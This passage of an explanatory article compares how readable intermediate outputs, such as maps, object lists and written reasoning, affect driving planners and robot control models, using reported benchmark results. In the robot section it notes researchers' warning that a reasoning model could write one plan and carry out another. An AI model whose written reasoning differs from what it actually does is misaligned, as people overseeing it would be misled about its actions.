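| Simple planner, no readable labels | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| Simple planner, starting from a network trained to draw maps | 0.52 m | 0.42% | 3.71% |
| The same start, with map drawing kept as a task | 0.96 m | 0.89% | 2.60% |
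| No cameras, only the car's own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

The third row shows map labels as a training aid. Starting from a network that had learned to draw maps improved all three measures, though the extra training could explain some of this. Keeping the map task made the planner better at staying on the road but worse on the other two measures, mainly on straight roads. On turns, the collision rate was 0.78% with the map task and 2.25% for the planner without any labels.

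Even the benefit of UniAD's occupancy map depends on the measure used. When Li and colleagues ran the released model, moving planned paths away from squares the map marked as occupied reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The correction accounted for other vehicles but not for the edge of the road.

It is therefore uncertain how much UniAD's readable outputs would improve real driving. Some of them may be unnecessary. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) argues that designers can remove some modules and preserve closed-loop performance if they keep the shared scene features.

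### Robots that write before they move

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements as tokens. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to write text before each movement. Asked to put a carrot in a bowl, it writes a plan, the current subtask ("move to the carrot") and a direction to move. It then writes the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects, and finally outputs the movement.

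The researchers compared this with the same base model trained to act immediately, using the same robot demonstrations. They ran 314 trials of each method on a real robot arm, including tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions.

| Model | Success, usual camera position | Success, new camera position |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 44% | 30% |
| Writes only subtasks | 48% | 48% |
| Writes subtasks, directions and positions | 66% | 64% |

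The full text raised success by 22 and 34 percentage points. Writing only the subtasks helped much less, particularly with the usual camera, so most of the benefit with that camera came from text describing where things were.

However, the reasoning model had more resources. Its training data included extra labels, the reasoning written by other AI systems such as Google's Gemini and an object detector. It also generated about 350 tokens per movement instead of 7, although the researchers saved time by reusing parts of the text over several movements.

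The text made some failures easy to diagnose. In one trial, the robot reached for a hammer because it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. A person could also correct the text. On the hardest tasks, one correction per attempt in everyday language, such as the true location of the screwdriver, raised success from 32% to 80%. The model that acted immediately benefited less from similar help. But the reasoning model still receives the image when it chooses a movement, and Zawalski and colleagues warn that it could write one plan and carry out another.

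### Training on text without writing it

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations for why the reasoning text helps. It might teach the network to notice useful things, make learning easier by breaking it into stages, or give the network more computation before it acts. They ran the tests on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. None of the models below wrote any reasoning when controlling the robot.

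| How training used the reasoning | Change in success |
|---|---|
| The model learned to write it, then learned to act | +5.4 points |
| The model could read it while learning to act, but didn't learn to write it | +2.9 points |
| The model learned writing and acting together, as separate tasks | +1.9 points |
| Meaningless tokens replaced it, in training and in use | −3.8 points |

The last row is evidence against extra computation as the explanation for the benefit, at least in this model of about a billion parameters. Learning to write the text first helped more than learning to write it as a separate task, which resembles the results with maps for driving.

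The best method on LIBERO-90 trained the model to write its reasoning before a movement, but left the reasoning out of some examples so that the model could act with or without writing it. Without writing, the model performed about as well as one that always wrote its reasoning. Both scored near 90%, so on these tasks the model kept nearly all the benefit without writing its reasoning.

The result held only partly on a real robot with more varied tasks. Models that learned from reasoning but didn't write it out beat the standard model by 10–19%, but the model that wrote out all its reasoning was still the most successful. When the model trained with gaps didn't write out its reasoning, it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the reasoning for 90 similar tasks but not for the thousands in a more diverse collection.

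They describe the silent models as about three times faster, at 3.5 or more actions per second compared with 1 to 1.2. This understates the difference because the reasoning model ran on a more powerful chip with optimised software. On the same consumer chip without that software, the reasoning model produced 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second and the standard model 3 to 4. At 0.5 actions per second, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres between actions.

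### Reasons for a path

Driving models can also write a reason, such as "slow down because the van ahead hides the crossing", before they choose a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) does this. People and automatic tools labelled reasoning for its training, another language model evaluated what it wrote, and the company tested it in a vehicle. A road test can show that such a model is fast enough to drive, but measuring the effect of the reasons would require comparing the same model with and without them, and ideally a third version that was trained on the reasons but did not write them while driving.

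Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses language more sparingly. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. A faster network handles immediate control, and the language model supplies hints about rare situations. For example, it might recommend another route when a vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. A diagram by Waymo's Paul Tsui in *ML at Waymo* (2026) includes "rationales" and text alongside learned vectors, but doesn't show how much the car's path depends on the rationales and text.

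Waymo's model also produces readable objects, but its driving decisions don't depend on them alone. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned vectors connect the parts of the model, while a separate set of objects and road features supports simulation, feedback during training and safety checks in the car. The safety layer compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. The planner can therefore respond to details an object list might omit, such as a pedestrian's posture, while the safety software still has explicit objects and road features to use. Such checks can still miss hazards they don't cover, as the kerb crossings in UniAD showed.

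### What deployed cars cannot show

Companies disagree about how much of this structure is necessary. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems", which go from sensor data directly to steering, didn't meet the company's safety standard at scale. Tesla moved toward an end-to-end system. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the older modular approach was much easier to debug, but that writing human values into code proved very difficult, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

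Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the system's readable objects. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate that effect either, because Waymo uses lasers, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and the companies have different data and computing resources. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start.

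Research comparisons can have the same problem. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents a driving model that uses no language and plans directly from camera features and navigation. On the same 202 scenes, the error three seconds ahead was about five times as large for UniAD, another driving model. The paper attributes this gap to training data rather than UniAD's design, because AutoE2E had trained on the collection of recordings that the scenes came from and UniAD had not.

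A company could measure the effect of the object list by training four planners on the same recordings, with the same sensors and computing power. The first would receive only the list, the second the list and learned features, and the third only learned features from a network never trained on object labels. The fourth would receive features from a network that had trained on the labels but no longer produced them, which would show how much of any benefit came from training on the labels. All four would need to drive in a closed-loop simulation with plenty of turns and hesitant pedestrians, because even a planner without cameras does well on a straight, empty road.
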